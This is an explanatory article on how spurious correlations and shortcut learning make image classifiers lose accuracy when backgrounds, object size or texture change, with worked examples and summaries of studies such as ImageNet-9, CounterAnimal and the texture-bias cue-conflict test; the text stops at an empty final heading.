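# Content change and spurious correlation: how changes in images and text lower model accuracy

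## What a spurious correlation is and how a change of content exposes it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a cue in the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show pasture, so a model trained on them can score well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects such failures from across the field. One model, meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

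Research communities with the same goal use different names for this problem, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was actually responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), uses the horse as its main example.

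A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". It learns from a training set, a collection of correctly labeled inputs. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its answers match those labels as closely as possible. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly. Developers usually measure it on a test set, which they hold back during training.

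A core feature is the part of the input that determines the correct label, and a spurious feature is a cue that merely tends to occur with that label. *DDB* (2025), a paper on rebalancing image data, gives an example from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. If the task is to label people as blond or not blond, hair colour is the core feature. Gender and hair length are spurious features, because blond people in this dataset tend to be women and to have long hair. A spurious correlation is often real (cows do graze on grass), but Ye and colleagues explain that it is called spurious because it tends to change when the data change.

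A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. Many shifts involve no spurious correlation. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) distinguishes between shifts in which a correlation from the training data no longer holds and shifts in which some attribute values were rare or missing in the training data. For example, a model can do badly on camels because its training set contained only four of them, even if no cue in the data was misleading.

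### Groups, average loss and worst-group loss

Cases in which a cue misleads the model are uncommon, so they have little effect on accuracy over a whole test set. Researchers therefore split the data into groups, one for each combination of a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious feature. For example, two animals and two backgrounds make four groups, one of which is cows on sand.

Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. If group $g=(y,a)$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the data, and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples inside it, the average loss is

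$$L_{\text{avg}}(f)=\sum_{g}\pi_g\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

and the worst-group loss is

$$L_{\text{wg}}(f)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the overall error rate and $1-L_{\text{wg}}$ is the worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

Standard training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made 4,795 training pictures by placing birds on new backgrounds. Only 56 showed waterbirds on land, so that group carried about 1.2% of the weight. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in its worst group. The two figures were 94.8% and 41.1% for classifying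 hair colour in CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% for judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. All three models had fitted their training sets almost perfectly, small groups included, so the gap appeared only on new examples. A large network can presumably memorise 56 pictures individually without learning anything that helps it classify other waterbirds on land.

### A constructed example

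The arithmetic behind such gaps is easiest to follow with made-up numbers. Those in this example come from no experiment.

Suppose a classifier can use two cues to tell cows from camels, and the two animals are equally common. The animal's shape, as far as the model can extract it, indicates the right label in 85% of the training photographs. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) does so in 95%. Given the label, errors in the two cues are independent.

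The best way to combine independent cues is to weigh each by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is how often the cue is right. Shape gets a weight of $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.73$ and background gets $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$. The weights matter only when the cues disagree, and then the combined rule always follows the background because its weight is larger. The cues disagree in 18.5% of the training photographs, and the background is right in 77% of those cases. The best possible rule for this training set therefore ignores the animal and is 95% accurate, compared with 85% for a rule that uses shape alone.

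Suppose the animals stay the same and only the backgrounds change. If each photograph gets a background at random, the rule scores 50%. If grass and sand are swapped in every photograph, it scores 5%. Worst-group accuracy was already zero on the original photographs, because the rule gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong.

Few real models collapse so completely, and a small change to the example shows why. Give the classifier two independent shape cues, perhaps the line of the back and the form of the head, each right 85% of the time. Together they weigh $1.73+1.73\approx 3.47$, which is more than 2.94, so they outvote the background whenever they agree. When they conflict, they cancel, and the background decides. Both shape cues are right in $0.85^2=0.7225$ of photographs and they conflict in $2\times 0.85\times 0.15=0.255$. If the background agrees with the label in a share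 $p$ of photographs, then

$$\text{accuracy}=0.7225+0.255\,p.$$

| Background agrees with the label | Shape cue alone | One shape cue and background | Two shape cues and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 85% | 95% | 96.5% |
| 50% (randomised) | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| 5% (reversed) | 85% | 5% | 73.5% |

The classifier with two shape cues depends on the background in only about a quarter of photographs, so it loses at most 23 points of accuracy, while the other classifier loses 90. A model that loses ten points when backgrounds change may therefore recognise cows fairly well and use the background only when its other cues are inconclusive.

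A classifier that used only the two shape cues and broke ties at random would score exactly the 85% in the middle row. Random backgrounds therefore only take away a helpful cue from this classifier, whereas reversed backgrounds push its accuracy 11.5 points below what its core features could support. A drop in accuracy mixes the loss of a helpful cue with the effect of a misleading one, and its size depends heavily on which kind of change the tester picked.

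### Why training favours such cues

In the constructed example, relying on the background is the right policy given those photographs. The fault lies in how the photographs were assembled, not in the training procedure. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many such links follow from natural relationships, such as where cattle graze. Others come from where and how people collected the data. Minimising average loss then leads the model to rely on these links, because the groups that contradict the cue are small and errors on them add little to the average.

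Networks also rely on easy cues when their training data contains more accurate ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment close to the constructed example. The data had 50 coordinates and two classes. A single cut along the first coordinate separated the classes with 95% accuracy. Every other coordinate could separate them perfectly, but only by a more complicated rule, because the classes lay in seven alternating bands along it. Networks trained without the first coordinate learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy on test data, but networks trained with it reached only about 95%. Randomising the first coordinate lowered the accuracy of these networks to 50%, while randomising all the others made no difference, which shows that the networks relied on the simpler rule.

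This tendency is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as the feature allows. They also found the bias in images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label, and four standard image networks used only the digit. The networks ignored the photographs even though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the spurious features in real datasets are also the simple ones.

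Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract it, for instance because its signal is strong or fills many pixels. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a second feature that was less predictive but more available. Because some reliance on a correlated cue is optimal, they compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data and counted only reliance beyond that classifier's as bias. When the second feature was available enough, networks favoured it over the core feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and more layers made it stronger. In a version with pictures, the colours of a circle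 and a square indicated the label, and a common image network tended to rely on the colour of the larger shape, even if that colour was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the animal does, have so much influence.

There is also theoretical evidence for this, at least for small networks. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, in a simplified setting, a network learns the spurious feature quickly in early training, while its weights for the core feature stay close to their random starting values.

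How far this applies to ordinary data is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because there was no general definition of a "feature" that could be applied to other data. In the experiments of *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), networks still made some use of the complex features when the simple cue was present only for certain subgroups. These networks are closer to the classifier with two shape cues than to the one that ignores the animal. Some spurious features do no harm. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a cue so hard to learn that the model doesn't use it and performs normally when the cue is removed.

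More data and larger models do not reliably help either. Geirhos and colleagues found it increasingly evident that shortcuts survive when datasets grow by orders of magnitude. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this in terms of description length. A learner moves from a simple cue to a complex feature only once the better fit shortens the description of the data by more than the added complexity lengthens the description of the model. More data increases the benefit of a better fit, so it can lead the learner to drop a trivial shortcut. It can also lead the learner to adopt a complicated but unreliable cue, in which case a smaller dataset would have been safer. The simulations in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reproduced a pattern seen in real data, where larger models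 had lower average error but higher error in the worst group.

### Why an ordinary test set does not show the problem

Developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so a cue that accompanies the label in the training set accompanies it equally often in the test set. In the constructed example, the rule that looks only at the background would score 95% on such a test set, while the rule that looks only at the animal would score 85%. A developer relying on this test would therefore choose the background rule and miss the error.

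Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures, since the network could go by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More pictures of the same kind, however many, could not distinguish these rules. Someone has to supply pictures for which the rules give different answers.

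### Changes that preserve the answer and changes that alter it

An answer-preserving change alters the input but not the correct answer. For example, a cow moved from a meadow to a beach is still a cow. If the model's answer changes, the model was sensitive to something that should not matter. An answer-altering change makes a different answer correct, as when a camel replaces the cow in the meadow or the meadow is left empty. A model that still answers "cow" has missed a relevant change. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that labelled a lush hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

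Each kind of test can miss failures that the other would find. A classifier that answers "cow" to everything would pass every answer-preserving test on cows. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of artificial images, notes that people use context too, and counts a cue as harmful only when it is enough to trigger a label with the object absent.

Some changes in content happen by chance, as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a camera trap is moved to a new forest. Other content is adversarially chosen, meaning that someone picks or searches for it because it makes a model fail. Adversarial filtering is a version of this that looks milder, in which the test's makers start from ordinary examples and keep only those that a given model gets wrong. Accuracy after a chance change and accuracy on adversarially chosen content measure different things. In the constructed example, the background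 rule is wrong one time in twenty in its usual surroundings, but it scores 0% if a tester keeps only cows on sand and camels on grass. That score correctly shows how the rule works, but it is useless as an estimate of how often the rule will fail unless someone has a motive to send it such pictures.

Content changes also differ from the better-known adversarial examples, in which an attacker changes the model's answer by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. A content change is visible and can occur without anyone intending it. A person can look at a cow on a beach and confirm that it is a cow, and photographers produce such pictures without trying. The two kinds of failure may still have a common cause. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the most damaging small perturbations concentrated over 99% of their strength on the simplest feature, and Geirhos and colleagues interpret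 adversarial examples as partly a consequence of shortcut learning.

### Harder inputs and the paired test

Accuracy may fall on photographs with unusual backgrounds because those photographs are harder, not because the model relied on the usual backgrounds. Suppose a classifier uses only shape and scores 85% on clear pictures. On foggy pictures, where the shape cue is right only 73.5% of the time, it scores 73.5%. In the table above, accuracy with reversed backgrounds was also 73.5%, but for a different reason.

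ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the field's standard test. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models lost 11% to 14% in accuracy on it even though nobody had moved an object or changed a background, and the paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images. A similar drop on newly gathered photographs with odd backgrounds is therefore not enough to show that the backgrounds had any effect. Showing that requires a comparison set of equal difficulty, and *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications, found that a suitable comparison has to be worked out separately for each dataset.

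Statistics can divide up a drop to some extent. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that predicts employment from census data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Call the training distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$, let $S$ be a distribution over the kinds of people common in both, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the expected loss on a person with characteristics $x$ in each state. The increase in loss is then the sum

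$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The first term is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia. The second term reflects a change in the relation between people's characteristics and employment, and the third covers kinds of people who rarely or never appeared in the West Virginia data.

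Which term of this sum reflects a spurious correlation depends on what $x$ stands for. If $x$ is the whole photograph, a cow on sand is a rare input, and the loss is counted in the last term. If $x$ is only the background, the loss is counted in the middle term, because the relation between sand and the label has changed. To allow for this, Cai and colleagues let the analyst use the model's internal features as $x$. A large middle term then suggests that those features do not have a stable relation to the label.

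A paired test checks for a spurious correlation more directly, by comparing the model's answers to two versions of an input that differ in a single respect. For example, the same cow, in the same pose and light, might appear once on grass and once on sand. Anything that makes the cow itself hard to recognise is in both pictures, so it cannot explain a difference between the answers. Shah and colleagues did something similar when they randomised coordinates, replacing one feature with a value from another example and leaving the rest unchanged.

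The editing used to make image pairs could itself lower accuracy, because cutting out a cow and pasting it onto another background leaves edges and odd lighting. A good control is to paste the cow onto a different meadow as well, which involves the same editing but keeps the background cue. If the model recognizes the cow on the second meadow but not on the beach, the editing is not the cause. The wrong answers also help identify the cause. General difficulty should scatter them over many labels, whereas a model that relies on the background should give the label that usually goes with the new background, such as "camel" for a cow on sand.

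## Animals and objects moved to other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a paired test with this control on ImageNet photographs. They needed to know where the object was in each photograph, and for part of ImageNet, people had already drawn bounding boxes, rectangles that enclose the object. Too few photographs had boxes to test ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels, so the researchers merged 370 of the labels into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs per class.

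The researchers cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that traces an outline from colours and edges, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They made empty backgrounds by deleting the whole box around the object and filling the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of the photograph. They didn't use a neural network to fill the hole because it might have learned to fill a gap in a picture of a flower by adding an insect.

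Xiao and colleagues then pasted the objects onto new backgrounds. In Mixed-Same, the background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a dog goes where a different dog had been. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a class picked at random. Mixed-Same is the control, because its pictures have the same rough edges and traces of the old background around the outline as those in Mixed-Rand. They call the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand the background gap.

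Two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time, show how much this control matters. One was trained on all of ImageNet, and the other on all ImageNet photographs of the nine classes.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| The nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

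Both models lose 20 or 21 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, so the Mixed-Same results are needed to tell them apart. The ImageNet model loses about 14 of its 20 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits, so those points are lost mainly because of the editing. The proportions are reversed for the nine-class model, which loses most of its points when the background no longer fits.

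Across ten models, the background gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on 144 narrow labels instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using sixteen times as much training data left it almost unchanged. More accurate ImageNet models tended to have smaller gaps. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand has risen since. The best of the ten models scored 78.0%, while Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that a large version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 91.9%.

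### What models learn from backgrounds alone

Xiao and colleagues also trained models on pictures from which they had removed the object. These models labelled about 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy comes from the object's size, which is still visible from the filled-in hole. A model trained only on objects against black still labelled about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly.

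Backgrounds can be informative without a model relying on them, so what models learn from ordinary training matters more. Models trained on normal photographs of the nine classes scored 42% to 46% on backgrounds alone, roughly the same as models trained only on backgrounds. Models trained on all of ImageNet scored only 12% to 21%, which fits their smaller gaps.

Xiao and colleagues estimate that a model trained on ImageNet-9 needs the background for about 35% of test photographs, meaning that it labels the full photograph correctly but fails when the object is on a random background. The estimate is probably too high, because the editing itself causes some of those failures. The same model's accuracy falls from 86.0% on the original photographs to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where each object is on a background from another photograph of the same class.

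### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

In the most quoted result from ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues chose backgrounds adversarially and found, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one that made the model answer with the background's class instead of the object's. This match between the wrong answer and the background suggests that the background caused the errors, rather than general difficulty.

"Some background" means at least one of all those tried. If the search used the whole test set, each object was paired with 3,600 backgrounds from other classes. Suppose, for illustration, that every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability $q$. The share of objects with at least one success in $n$ attempts would then be

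$$1-(1-q)^n,$$

which reaches 87.5% at $n=3600$ if $q$ is only about 0.06%, or one attempt in 1,700. The true rate is probably much higher, because some objects are easy to overwhelm and others resist almost everything. Still, the 87.5% figure is compatible with a very wide range of failure rates.

In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the nine-class ResNet-50 got 24% of Mixed-Rand pictures wrong, counting errors of every kind. The most damaging insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of objects that were not insects. An attacker who could choose the most damaging insect background for each object would raise that figure to 67%. The problem is much rarer in unedited photographs. A model trained on ImageNet-9 got about 3% of the original test photographs wrong apparently because of the background, since it recognised the same objects on a random background.

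### CounterAnimal and natural photographs

Pasted pictures never look quite natural, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected real photographs of animals in different surroundings for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They mainly tested CLIP, which learns from captioned images on the web. They used CLIP to compare each photograph with the phrase "A photo of" followed by each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and took the closest match as the classification.

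The photographs came from iNaturalist, a site where people share observations of wildlife. Wang and colleagues discarded unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand with categories such as water, snow, grass and sky. They then ran one CLIP model on all the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background where the model was most accurate into an easy group, and those with the background where it was least accurate into a hard group. This is a form of adversarial filtering, applied to whole backgrounds instead of single photographs. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used for this selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow, compared with 70.9% on grass.

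In the table below, ViT-B/32 is an image network and ViT-L/14 is a larger one. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are public collections of captioned web images, with DataComp-1B filtered more strictly.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected the photographs) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
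| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first row exaggerates the problem, because that model's own mistakes determined the groups. Averaging over 80 wordings of the text prompt, instead of keeping only the wording from the selection, was enough to cut its drop to 23.5 points. But CLIP models that had no part in the selection also lost accuracy. Larger models and models trained on filtered data lost less, while adding more training data of the same kind helped little.

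Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to the cues in CounterAnimal. This is surprising because CLIP did much better than ImageNet models on earlier tests of distribution shift. But the difference is small between models that do equally well on the easy photographs. ResNet-50 and the larger LAION model both score about 81% on those photographs, and their drops differ by only two points. The same is true of the last CLIP model in the table and ConvNeXt-L, which both score about 89%.

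The stronger evidence comes from repeating the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. The ResNet-50's accuracy drop rose from 15.4 to 27.7 points, as expected for the model used to make the selection. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32, which had played no part in either selection, also saw its drop rise, from 15.5 to 22.9 points, while the drop for OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture fell from 23.5 to 19.8. Models with similar training data evidently have trouble with the same photographs. This supports Wang and colleagues' main point that whether a cue is spurious depends on the training data. A test built around the cues that ImageNet models rely on can therefore make CLIP look more robust than it is.

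To find the source of the bias, they also searched LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same kind, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. The easy background was more common for most animals, but exceptions included arctic foxes, which appeared on snow 23 times and on grass 26 times.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of training data more directly by placing objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds, with a colour assigned to each class. Colour made little difference at first to a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the part that processes the picture. It scored 69.7% on pictures with the assigned colours and 68.3% when the colours belonged to other classes. They then fine-tuned the model on pictures in which each class had its assigned colour 80% of the time. The model came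 to rely on colour, scoring 95.7% with the assigned colours and 0.8% with the others. Ordinary training on labels, without captions, did almost as badly, at 94.4% and 5.3%.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

CounterAnimal compares separate photographs of different individual animals. The vulture in a tree and the vulture against the sky are different birds, and the one in the tree may also have its wings folded or be in shade. The selection puts the background with the lowest accuracy into the hard group, whether the background or something else made those photographs difficult.

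Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by removing the backgrounds. Their method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), uses a segmentation model to divide the picture into separate objects. For each object, it makes a version of the picture cropped to that object, with everything else in grey. It then gives the classifier the version most likely to show the main subject. If the background caused the whole difference between the groups, removing the background should eliminate that difference. For a large CLIP model, the difference shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

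Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs are simply harder by about 8 to 10 points, and that backgrounds contribute to the drop but may not be its main cause. One possible weakness is that the 8.5 figure comes from a version of OCCAM that uses the correct label to choose among the objects, but this matters little because a version that does not use the label gives 8.8. Cropping is a bigger complication because it enlarges small animals, so part of the 6.5-point improvement could come from size. But masks may leave some background around the animal, so part of the remaining 8.5 points could still be due to the background.

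For AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the mask as an extra input, the drop shrinks from 17.0 points to 15.2. This is weaker evidence, since AlphaCLIP still receives the background. Together, the results suggest that around half of CounterAnimal's drop has nothing to do with backgrounds, at least for this large CLIP model. The polar bear figures and others like them need a similar reduction as estimates of the background's effect, though nobody has measured it for each animal.

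OCCAM is currently more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. On Mixed-Rand, it raised the large CLIP model's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.2% when it used the correct label to find the object. Without the label, accuracy fell to 88.6%, because the method sometimes picked the wrong part of the picture.

### Small objects and objects in the corner

Photographers tend to make their subject large and central. In ImageNet, the object's bounding box covers about half of the picture on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested what happens when the object is smaller or off-centre. For their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they erased the object from each photograph and used a neural network to fill the hole. They then pasted the object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own repaired background or the repaired background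 of a random photograph.

These are the results for ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five models they tested, which scores 85.9% on unedited photographs.

| Share of the picture taken up by the object's box | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
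| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

An object's size affects accuracy far more than its position does. For centred objects, a random background lowers accuracy by 12 points at the largest size and 39 at the smallest, while moving the object to the corner lowers it by 3 to 10 points on either kind of background.

The way Fatima and colleagues made the pictures probably exaggerates this growth. They pasted the whole bounding box, which included some of the original background, and larger boxes included more of it. When they pasted only the object, cut out along its outline, a random background lowered accuracy by 25 points at the largest size and 32 at the smallest. Small objects were still much harder to recognise, but the effect of the background depended less on size. The dataset also has no equivalent of Mixed-Same. An object matches its own background in light and colour but does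 not match a random one, so the comparison mixes the effect of the background with that of the editing.

In a second version, Fatima and colleagues chose the backgrounds deliberately. They took ten animal classes, nearly all dog breeds, that models identify mostly from the animal itself, and put them in scenes that models recognise even without the object, such as "volleyball" and "snorkel" scenes. With a quarter-sized object in the centre, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell from 83.2% on the original background to 45.4%, and with the object in the corner it fell from 79.8% to 17.0%. Some of these mistakes may not be real errors, since "volleyball" is a reasonable answer for a picture that shows a volleyball as well as a small dog in the corner. Some backgrounds may still contain the object their label names, because nobody erased objects for which ImageNet had no box.

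### Training on random backgrounds

If models rely on backgrounds because backgrounds predict the label, training them on pictures where backgrounds do not predict it should reduce that reliance. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the Mixed-Rand version of ImageNet-9 and compared it with one trained on the original photographs. On Mixed-Rand test pictures, the model trained on Mixed-Rand scored 71.5% and the other scored 53.6%. On Mixed-Next, where the background always comes from the next class on the list and so never matches the object, the scores were 71.1% and 48.8%. When shown only backgrounds, the model trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15%, barely better than guessing.

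This training also lowered accuracy on the original photographs, from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of that 13-point loss seems to come from training on edited pictures, and only about two points from losing the background cue. Another ResNet-50, trained on Mixed-Same, saw the same kind of cut-and-paste pictures with the background cue intact, and it scored only 75.0% on the original photographs.

Fatima and colleagues obtained a similar gain by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures for every combination of size, position and background. When objects were in the centre of a random background, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 54.6% for the smallest objects and from 55.9% to 75.3% for the largest, which was within two points of the result on the original background. More general ways of varying the training pictures, such as erasing patches or blending two images, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy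 on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered its accuracy on the largest objects, in the corner of a random background, from 46.6% to 36.4%.

In both of these experiments, the test pictures were edited the same way as the training pictures, so a model could do well by adapting to pasted images in particular. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained on pasted pictures and tested on natural ones. Their method builds on a property of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, which both represent a picture as a vector, or list of numbers. Over 300,000 pasted pictures, the vector for the whole picture pointed in nearly the same direction as the sum of separate vectors for the object and the background. The similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, versus 0.72 for a network of the same design trained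 on ImageNet labels.

If the background is roughly an added term, averaging can remove it. Zaazou and Thomas paste one object onto $K$ different backgrounds and average the resulting vectors to get a target, or anchor:

$$a \approx v_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}$$

As $K$ grows, the last term approaches the average of all backgrounds, which is the same for every object and so carries no information about the object's class. The method then trains the image encoder until every pasted picture of the object yields a vector close to this anchor.

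The test on natural photographs used similar birds from CounterAnimal, pairing bramblings with bulbuls and ptarmigans with prairie chickens. A simple classifier on top of the encoder learned from photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher with the retrained encoder than with the original. The retrained encoder also beat a control trained on the same pasted pictures with ordinary labels, so exposure to random backgrounds explains only part of the gain. However, choosing between two birds is much easier than choosing among 1,000 labels, and the test has the same unequal difficulty as CounterAnimal.

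Another of their experiments shows that tests using only pasted pictures can be misleading. Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one for each class, and trained the encoder as before. It still reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on pasted pictures, but only 11.7% on a real-world test. The encoder had learned to ignore backgrounds but had lost most of its information about objects.

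Even with proper anchors, the retrained encoder becomes worse at recognising backgrounds when a task requires it. The method also works only if someone can separate the misleading cue from the object by cutting along an outline. Zaazou and Thomas note that it would not work on CelebA, where the cue is part of the person in the photograph.

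## Objects given another texture or drawn in another style

Cutting an object out of its background does not remove misleading cues on the object itself. One such cue is texture, a surface pattern such as an elephant's wrinkled skin or a cat's fur. In ordinary photographs, texture and shape nearly always indicate the same label, so a normal test set cannot show which one a network uses.

For a long time, the evidence was mixed on whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process a picture by sliding the same small filters across it, recognise objects by shape or by texture. Many researchers believed that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But CNNs could also recognise pictures that kept their texture and lost their overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lack the texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*,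 Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested CNNs on images whose shape and texture indicated different objects.

### The cue-conflict experiment

They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another but keeps the first picture's contours, to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture could conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

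When shown an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave a 63.9% probability to Indian elephant. Its next two predictions were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan. It gave the same three labels, in the same order, to a patch of elephant skin alone.

People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to stop the brain from processing the picture further. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

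Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network sees 200 such pictures and names the shape 33 times, the texture 117 times and something else 50 times. Its shape bias is $33/(33+117)=22\%$. The calculation leaves out the 50 other answers, so a much worse network, with 11 shape answers, 39 texture answers and 150 others, would also score 22%.

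People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks, so these percentages cover only the pictures in which the person or network recognised one of the two cues.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tried removing texture without replacing it. People and networks recognised greyscale versions of the objects as well as the originals. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings made by an edge detector. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on line drawings simply because they look unfamiliar, so the researchers treated the conflict pictures, which look more like photographs, as the decisive test.

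### Training on restyled pictures

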